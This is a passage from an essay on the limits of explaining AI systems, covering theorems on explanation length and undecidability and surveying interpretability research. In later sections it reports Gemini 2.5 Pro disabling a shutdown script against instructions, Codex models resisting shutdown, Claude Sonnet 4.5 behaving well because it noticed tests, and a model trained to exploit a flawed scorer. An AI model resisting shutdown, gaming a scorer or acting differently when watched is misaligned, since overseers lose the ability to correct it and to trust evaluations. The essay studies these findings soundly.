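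Yampolskiy makes a more general argument by comparing explaining a decision to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that a program can restore the original exactly. He relies on a proof that no lossless method can shorten every string. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same is true at every length.

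The counting proves a result about strings, but applying that result to decisions depends on two unproven assumptions. The first is that an explanation must preserve everything in the model and the data, as a compressed file does. The second is that the decisions AI systems actually make are among the incompressible ones. Ordinary text and photographs compress well because they are far from random, and the same may be true of decisions by a network that learned from regularities in its data. Yampolskiy adds that a system limited to explainable decisions would make worse ones. It could, but not in cases where an explainable option is as good as any other.

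Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility rests on analogies. Some degree courses require higher test scores than others, and he argues that some ideas may similarly require more intelligence than any human has. Simple automata can't recognise some languages that more powerful ones can, and people may be similarly limited compared with a superintelligence. But he concedes that people with infinite time would belong to the same class as the machine. The automata analogy therefore illustrates a shortage of time and memory, which fits the middle form of the thesis and not the strong one.

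Yampolskiy also maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so on this mapping some decisions would have no explanation. Yampolskiy warns that the mapping may not preserve what the decisions are about. The two cases also differ because every decision by a neural network has a finite record of the arithmetic that led to it, whereas an unprovable statement has no proof in the system.

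### A theorem about length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a more precise result, using two measures from information theory.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The digits 01 repeated a million times make a string two million characters long, but one line of code can print it. For a record of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that prints it. Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, the length of the shortest program that prints an output when given the input.

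Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Here, it is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the output. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8, the same as if there were eight equally likely outputs. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the model was 3 bits short of certainty.

The theorem covers every AI system that runs on a computer, every input *x*, every output *y*, and every completely faithful explanation *e* of how the system responds to *x*:

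−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

- *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system gives output *y* to input *x*, so −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the logarithm of the perplexity. It is small when the system predicts well.
- |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *L* is the largest number of bits that any character takes up. For plain English text *L* is 7. *L*|*e*| is therefore the explanation's length in bits.
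- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the input.
- *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. Such an explanation is complete and faithful about the system's behaviour, but it need not include causes.

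The proof uses a completely faithful explanation to help describe the output. If you want to send *y* to a friend who already has *x*, you can first send the explanation, which your friend uses to work out how likely each possible output was. You then send *y* in a code that gives likelier outputs shorter codewords. With a standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, this takes only about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The term 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) covers the bits that mark where the explanation stops and the code starts. Your friend can now reconstruct *y*, so the whole message can't be shorter than *C*(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest possible description of *y* given *x*.

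Suppose a system works in a complex environment, so that *C*(*y*|*x*) is large, and performs well, so that −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) is small. A completely faithful explanation has to make up the difference. If *C* is a million bits and −log *Q* is 100,000, the explanation needs at least about 129,000 characters, leaving *c* aside. Suzuki and Wang conclude that an explanation can't be both interpretable and completely faithful when the environment is complex and the system performs well. They measure interpretability only by length, because an explanation too long to read can't be legible, whatever it contains. They usually advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter.

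### How much text does the theorem require?

For ordinary answers, the theorem requires only a short explanation. Suppose an output has a complexity of 5,000 bits and the system gave it a probability of 1 in 2^2000, so that −log *Q* is 2,000 bits. These figures are only illustrative, since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If we ignore *c*, the explanation and the logarithmic term must supply the remaining 3,000 bits. The logarithmic term supplies about 23, which leaves 2,977 for the explanation, or about 425 characters at 7 bits per character. At the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute, a person could read it in under half a minute.

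Longer outputs raise the minimum length of an explanation, but never much above the length of the output. A program can always contain *y* and print it, so *C*(*y*|*x*) exceeds the length of *y* by at most a constant. An output with a complexity of 5,000 bits must be at least about 714 characters long. Even if the system had been certain of that output, the theorem would require only about 711 characters of explanation. Similarly, the explanation of 129,000 characters is for an output of at least about 143,000.

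The constant *c* weakens the requirement further, because it is negative and includes minus three times the length of the program that turns explanations into probabilities. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the right-hand side of the inequality falls from 5,000 to about 1,980. The 2,000 bits from −log *Q* exceed this, so the theorem requires no explanation. The factor of three comes from a loose step in the proof, and a tighter version would reduce it to one. Even then, a program of about 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, would remove the requirement. A program that could turn English prose into exact probabilities would surely be much longer, so the inequality matters only for outputs much longer than that program.

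Not all complexity needs to be explained, either. Suppose a system's task is to print 5,000 fair coin tosses. Nearly every correct output has a complexity close to 5,000 bits. The best possible system gives each sequence a probability of 1 in 2^5000, so −log *Q* is also 5,000 and the required length is zero. "It prints 5,000 fair coin tosses" is a short, complete and true explanation of that system. The theorem still holds because it defines good performance as low perplexity, which no system could achieve on this task.

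To show that perplexity does not always absorb the complexity in this way, Suzuki and Wang construct a case with one input and one correct output, a long string with no shorter description. A good system prints that string with certainty, so −log *Q* is zero and the explanation has to supply all the complexity. This proves that the inequality is not always empty. But a complete explanation is "It always prints the following", followed by the string. This explanation is barely longer than the output, and a patient reader could check it character by character.

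Most answers from a language model probably fall between the coin tosses and the fixed string. Part of an answer's complexity comes from the many ways of wording it, and −log *Q* accounts for that part. Another part comes from facts that the model reliably gets right, which a completely faithful explanation has to include.

An explanation may have to be much longer if it must also cover the computation. Suzuki and Wang point out that *y* can include a network's internal numbers as well as its output. For Leela's knight sacrifice, *y* would then contain most of the printout of the network's arithmetic, and no complete explanation could be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces all those numbers. This limit is real, but few people asking about the knight move would want that kind of completeness.

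### Explaining the whole model

Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation covering every input must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for a single input. This minimum is still small. If a system never writes more than 10,000 characters, the theorem never requires an explanation of its behaviour much longer than that.

Their appendix contains far larger numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so would need about 14 years to read them all. The world record for memorising the digits of pi corresponds to at most 233,000 bits. These figures confirm that a list of parameters isn't legible, but they don't show that every complete explanation is that long.

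We can get a higher minimum from the same theorem by treating a million questions as one long input and their answers as one long output. An explanation of the whole model has to cover this batch too. If the model assigns each answer a probability close to 1, and each answer contains 100 bits of information that can't be worked out from the questions or the other answers, the explanation needs about 100 million bits. Reading it would take about nine days without a break. So if a model's answers contain enough unrelated facts, no complete explanation of the model can be short.

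This supports the middle form of the thesis for a complete explanation of a whole model's behaviour. But an explanation that is long for this reason would be like an encyclopedia with easy-to-read entries. Although nobody could read all of it, someone asking about one answer might need only one entry.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, derives a limit for whole models more directly, by treating both the model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. If the explanation gave the same output as the model for every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, so the model couldn't be more complex than its explanation. Any significantly simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model on at least one input. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't establish how complex any actual model is, or whether the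 disagreements would be common or serious.

A short description can also be hard to understand, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Suppose a chess network learned entirely from games against itself, with every random choice fixed in advance by a starting number. The training program and that number determine every parameter, so together they describe the network completely, and they may be far shorter than the list of parameters. But nobody could tell from the training program why the network gives up a knight in some position. Yampolskiy quotes a similar warning from Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information but not how hard it is to understand. Theorems about length may therefore understate the difficulty of explaining a model.

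### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a stronger conclusion from the history of AI. In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge as IF–THEN rules. These systems did well in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI.

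Cheng gives a proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that someone could fully explain a large language model. According to Cheng, this person would have a set of human-readable rules that described the model's behaviour on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have historically been weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that rules can't fully capture.

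The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The historical evidence concerns rules that people managed to write by hand, but the rules in the imagined explanation could be of any length. The failure of short rule books therefore doesn't show that a long enough one would fail.

Some set of rules exactly matches any given language model, because the model runs on a digital computer, which stores each number with limited precision and follows a definite rule at every step. Yampolskiy observes that any AI could in principle become a huge decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. Cheng comes close to conceding that such rules exist, allowing that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case.

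Cheng replies that the real obstacle is the way variables depend on one another, not length. The *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, describes an extraordinarily skilled butcher called Cook Ding. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and much else, and the best value for each depends on all the others. Cheng argues that separate rules can't capture variables that are continuously coupled in this way. But mutual dependence doesn't prevent a short description. The planets all pull on one another at once, and a few lines of equations describe how. Cheng would rightly call these equations an approximation. For a language model on a digital computer, however, exact rules are available, and the only problem is that there are too many of them.

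Cheng also argues that a language model couldn't explain itself, because Gödel showed that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and doesn't prevent it from describing itself. Many computer programs, for example, print their own complete code. A language model's copy of its own parameters would still be useless as an explanation, for the same reason as any other list of parameters.

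The builders of expert systems interviewed specialists for decades and never produced rules of a readable length that could do what language models do. This failure gives some support to the idea that no such rules exist. It is weaker evidence about what researchers could find by examining a trained network, because a network is easier to study than a specialist's brain, and researchers have already explained parts of some networks.

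If no readable set of rules covered a whole model, any such set would leave out at least one capability. It wouldn't follow that the capabilities left out are exactly the valuable ones. Language models can convert temperatures and sort lists, for example, and short rules completely capture both of these useful tasks.

### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that the theory of computation puts the behaviour of advanced AI beyond analysis. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version for the class of all machines built from recurrent neural networks, which feed earlier results into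 later steps.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI alignment, treating a model as aligned if its outputs satisfy some fixed judge. The proof relies on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose some procedure could determine, for every program, whether it is aligned. For any program *M*, you could write a new program that runs *M* and then gives only outputs that satisfy the judge. If *M* never finishes, the new program never gives an output and so doesn't count as aligned. You could therefore find out whether *M* finishes by checking the new program for alignment. Since Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every *M*, no procedure can determine alignment for every program.

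This rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a programmer can prove that a certain ten-line program multiplies correctly, even though no procedure can check every possible program for correct multiplication.

A particular AI model is finite if it accepts inputs up to some maximum length and stores its numbers with limited precision, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for very strong limits on verification but accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe.

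That search is impossible in practice. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions, far too many for any computer to examine. A language model that reads 1,000 pieces of words at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^4699 possible inputs. So the obstacle for a single model is the amount of computation the search needs, and a proof can sometimes make the search unnecessary. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without trying every pair.

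Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem recurs when a system can rewrite itself. No procedure can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. This result allows the system to grow without limit. On a computer with fixed memory, the system can turn into only a finite number of other programs, so exhaustive search is again possible in principle but not in practice.

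Fox (2024) disputes that Rice's theorem applies so widely. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* concludes that the theorem can't in general prove it impossible to recognise traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral in arbitrary machines.

Rice's theorem also has little to do with explanation, because it concerns only a program's inputs and outputs. Whether Leela looks ahead depends on how it computes its moves, and a different network could make the same moves without looking ahead.

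### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has argued that for some processes there is no quicker way to find out what will happen than to carry out every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. Cheng reports that Wolfram has extended the idea to machine learning, arguing that if people allowed only systems they could understand, those systems would lack the power that irreducible processes provide.

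Some processes are irreducible, but that doesn't show that any particular network is. Even if a network were irreducible, people could still predict its answer to a question by running a copy, which usually takes seconds. Running a copy wouldn't help if the system's behaviour depended on events that nobody could reproduce in a test. Irreducibility also concerns how fast someone can predict a result, whereas an investigator working after the event may have a record of every step and can look for the ones that made a difference.

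People rarely need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells of a cellular automaton into larger cells and looked at them only at intervals. In every class of automata that Wolfram had identified, they found some whose larger cells followed a rule of their own. At least one of these automata was irreducible and could carry out any computation. *Prediction* (2010) identifies it as rule 110 and describes the simplified version as relatively simple and predictable. According to *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, almost all cellular automata can be simplified in this way at a large enough scale.

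However, the simplified version may leave out what someone wants to know. Rule 110 can run any program, and it can be very hard to tell whether a program will ever finish. A summary that was always easy to predict couldn't show whether each program finishes, because it would then solve the halting problem. Similarly, it could be easy to predict how often an AI model will refuse requests over the next month, but very hard to predict whether any of its million replies will contain a dangerous instruction.

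### Approximate explanations and single properties

The results about length apply only to explanations that are exactly right. An explanation fails the standard of Rao's theorem if it mispredicts the model's output on even one input in a trillion. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate faithfulness to future work.

Rao approaches approximation by asking how small the error can be for an explanation of a given length. The answer depends on how one measures error. An explanation may be very accurate on average over typical inputs but badly wrong in the worst case. A model's behaviour may also be easier to explain on inputs close to a particular one than on all inputs.

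Even a completely random rule has shorter approximate explanations. If a rule answers yes or no at random to each of about a million inputs, an exact explanation has to list every answer, which takes about a million bits. By a standard result in information theory, a description that is right for 90% of the inputs needs about 53% of that length, and one that is right for 75% needs about 19%. Rao states that for nearly all random rules, even an explanation almost as long as the full list must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. That can't be correct, and the proof adds up the probabilities incorrectly.

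Close approximations save much less. Describing the random rule correctly for 99% of inputs still takes about 92% of the full length. A trained network should be easier to approximate than a random rule because its behaviour has patterns, but none of these theorems shows how much easier. The 1% of inputs that an approximation gets wrong may also matter more for safety than the other 99%.

An explanation of a single property can be both short and exact. Suppose we only ask whether an AI system's reply will contain a certain password. For any one request, the answer is yes or no. If we substitute that answer for *y* in Suzuki and Wang's inequality, *C*(*y*|*x*) is at most a small constant, and the theorem no longer sets a minimum length for the explanation. If a reliable filter deletes the password from every reply, then "the filter deletes it" completely explains why the password never appears,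 however complicated the model is.

Other properties may have no explanation that is short, complete and true. Whether a model will mislead its user is also a yes-or-no question in each conversation, but the shortest rule that always predicts the answer correctly could be nearly as complicated as the model.

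## How much of a model's inner working can researchers explain now?

The theorems about length do not establish how much simpler than the model a good approximate explanation could be. Researchers have to look inside real models to find out, and their field is called interpretability. In its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, they try to reconstruct a network's computation step by step, much as an engineer might recover the source code of a compiled program.

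### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

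A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a large set of neurons then processes the information at each token. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes their activations hard to interpret.

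Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a model's neurons using 30 million artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. To label a feature, they looked at the texts that activate it. For example, some features are active on texts about Texas.

They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which points are features and lines are influences. They removed the points and lines that contributed little and manually grouped features with similar meanings. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that favour naming a capital. Together, these lead the model to answer "Austin".

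At this stage the graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the imitation rather than Claude itself. After fixing the labels and groups, the researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

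In the most convincing test, researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. In the Dallas sentence, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, there would be no reason to expect that answer.

Some of the other agreement between the graph and the tests is weaker evidence, because the method holds Claude's internal numbers fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers.

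*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the same steps in another model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of artificial features. The researchers could also change the model's answers by adjusting small groups of neurons. In both studies, people had to interpret the graphs by hand, but *ADAG* (2026) uses the same set of questions about capitals to test software that writes the descriptions automatically.

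The two-step account is a causal explanation that anyone can follow, and attempts to disprove it have failed. But it is incomplete even for this one word. The graph also contains a direct line from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they think even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

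The method itself causes some of the gaps. The features don't reproduce the neurons' activity exactly, so each graph contains "error nodes" that stand for the difference and that nobody can interpret. The researchers also took the attention patterns from the original model as given, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there. Pruning the graph and grouping the features removes more detail.

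These gaps make it risky to conclude that a mechanism is absent. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for instance, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" sometimes become active before the second line begins. When researchers suppress the preferred word, the model writes a different line that ends naturally in another rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the features may not have captured its plan.

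An explanation can also pass an intervention test while leaving out the strongest cause. The same researchers studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek high marks from a flawed scoring system, which supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When the researchers suppressed the features for the scoring system's biases, the answer changed to "vegetables", which seems to confirm that the model was seeking a higher mark. But the graph showed that this route was quite weak. Several stronger routes ran from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, straight to chocolate. Training had apparently given the model a habit, no longer dependent on the scorer, of mentioning chocolate in recipes.

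The researchers found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they examined, and they conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Each graph also explains only a single token, while an AI agent may write many thousands during a task.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of reconstructing whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour the team now cared about most, such as how large models work through long tasks with tools. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating directly, like recognising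 when someone was testing them.

Their other reason was that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal numbers into a short list of active features. They measured progress by how closely the features reproduced the original numbers, but they didn't know how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more by testing the features on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a detector built from interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. They got similarly poor results when they tried to make models forget things.

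The reconstruction error also showed no sign of disappearing. Larger autoencoders picked up new concepts that had previously been part of the error, so the error had not been just noise.

Simpler methods sometimes did better. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers compared the model's internal numbers on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this method, despite all the work put into them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused some of the 8%. They doubt this but consider it important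 to check.

In another case, researchers explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation may not apply to other models, though. The research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same change.

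The team now looks for narrower research goals that it can test. Researchers might try to find a hidden goal that colleagues trained into a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving people. If they fail, they know they didn't understand the model well enough.

This change of course is good evidence that full explanations were far off in 2025, since these researchers had strong reasons to want the original plan to succeed. It is much weaker evidence that full explanations are impossible. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they say they can't rule out that the more ambitious goal would work with more time and money. A commenter on their post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within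 ten years. The team partly agrees, and its members differ over how much open-ended research to do.

### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

Within a year, another group of researchers had become much more optimistic about interpreting the individual parts of a network. The older view was that a neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" (Anthropic, 2023), because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could interpret the network, so they built artificial features to do this.

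Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced this idea and now thinks he misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can mean different things. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

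The estimate comes from preliminary audits of what activates each neuron and what effects its activation has. Many apparently unrelated functions turned out to be connected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, which responds to the Titanic, seemed to have additional functions because the researchers' software analysed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come.

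Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly for steam engines and voyages in general. So the 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten neurons have a precise definition.

Cammarata's colleagues tested such descriptions more formally on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the model estimated the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing the real neuron with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The descriptions work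 best when the neuron fires strongly, and some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the Gospel of John and on text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics.

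They read these contributions using a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). They checked their readings by switching off neurons or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

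The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron that contributes one concept in recipes and an unrelated one in legal documents would not have one main job, but it would pass Shone and Dunlap's test because it never contributes both at once. Still, both results are much better than researchers expected in 2023, when the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

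Neurons have also done reasonably well on the kind of practical tasks that Nanda and colleagues call for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that using neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using methods that require extra training. Neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

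It is less clear how accurate the descriptions are on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do with something new, and asks for tests of Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. A neuron might have a clear function in ordinary text and do something quite different on these inputs.

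### Real mechanisms or statistical artefacts?

Some critics doubt that interpretability researchers are discovering anything inside the models. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse the field of reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. They compare the field to early research on intelligence. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises correlations, to combine the results of many different tests, and took the main factor to be a real quantity in people's heads. But factor analysis will produce a factor from any set of measurements, even one that combines, in the paper's example, oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

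A sparse autoencoder has a similar weakness. It returns a list of features for any numbers it receives, and a person can usually think of a label for some of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random, even though these networks have learned nothing for the methods to find. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis falsely detected activity related to social emotions.

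Weatherby and colleagues also note that researchers at different laboratories disagree about what a model's internal representations are and how to find them. Changing views of neurons support this point. In about three years, some of the same researchers went from regarding neurons as hopelessly tangled to calling them clean, and one of the field's standard examples turned out to be a mistake.

Intervention experiments are the best evidence that features are not just accidents of the statistics. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been a statistical accident, the model would have had no reason to give that answer. Spearman could not run a similar test, because he could not replace one person's general intelligence with another's and see whether their test scores changed as predicted.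 An untrained network could not pass the test, because it doesn't know the capital of any state. Arora and colleagues also found the same intermediate step in a different company's model without using artificial features, so the features probably didn't create it.

Intervening on a model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can find plausible explanations even in random networks. A researcher who tests enough components will find one that changes the output, and may then invent a reason for the change. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Predicting the result beforehand also helps, especially when the prediction specifies the model's new answer and not just that the answer will change.

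Interventions give good grounds for believing that Claude goes through a step about Texas before answering "Austin", but they don't show that features are the basic units of its computation. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the notion of a feature "fuzzy". Features and neurons may both be useful ways of dividing up the same process. Weatherby and colleagues are right to object when someone infers a general theory of how AI thinks from a successful intervention.

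### Do legible parts make a legible whole?

Even if every neuron had one clear job, that would not guarantee that anyone could understand the network. Someone who knows only how each chess piece moves can't explain a knight sacrifice by the chess engine Leela. They would also need to know how the pieces work together in that position, and a language model has far more neurons than a chess game has pieces.

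One way to estimate how many neurons matter is to switch off the weakest ones and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the parts of their model that they tested, choosing them afresh each time. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This seems to suggest that a person could ignore most of the network.

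inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons remain. In a study of 23 open models, they kept the 2.9% limit and counted the neurons that each model needed at each token. Within a family of models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was roughly sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite, over narrower ranges of size. They also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, if the count includes a group of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

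At ten seconds per description, a person would need 33 days without a break to read about the 286,000 neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. The person would still not know how the neurons interact. They form about 41 billion pairs, and even if only one pair in a million mattered, that would leave 41,000 interactions to understand.

Answering an ordinary question about a model is easier than these figures suggest. The 286,000 neurons are those needed to keep all the model's predictions nearly as good as before, and many of them do obvious things. Lindsey and colleagues found, for instance, that when a model does a sum, many features merely register that the text is about numbers or make a number more likely as the answer. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at 95 can skip these. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether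 a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

In other ways, the figures are too optimistic. A 2.9% increase in loss is an average, and could hide serious errors on the few tokens where a rare mechanism matters. Neurons can also do different things in different contexts, so a description that is right for one prompt may not apply to the next. And some networks compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes the component look less important than it was.

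Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to keep unrelated concepts apart in the neurons but to compress them in the channel that carries information from one layer to the next. Each neuron could then be easy to describe while the information passed between layers remained hard to read.

This evidence supports the weak form of the thesis. Nobody has a full causal explanation of how any large language model produces its answers, and the best published method gave satisfying partial explanations for about a quarter of the prompts its inventors tried.

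The middle form also gains some support, because the number of neurons that matter rises with model size, even though each may be easy to describe. But an explanation could be far shorter than the neuron count suggests if researchers found larger units that summarised thousands of neurons without losing much, as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this will work only in part. They think networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability research has made good progress on the legible structure but little on the messy rules.

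The strong form has no comparable support. The parts that researchers have identified stand for things people can understand, such as Texas, rhymes and the Titanic. This is partly a selection effect, because people can only label what they recognise. An alien concept would probably end up among the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand, or in the error nodes of an attribution graph, but so would an ordinary concept that nobody has worked out yet. Larger autoencoders have recovered concepts from what had been error, which shows that at least some of the unexplained remainder was ordinary.

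## Do a model's own words tell us why it acted?

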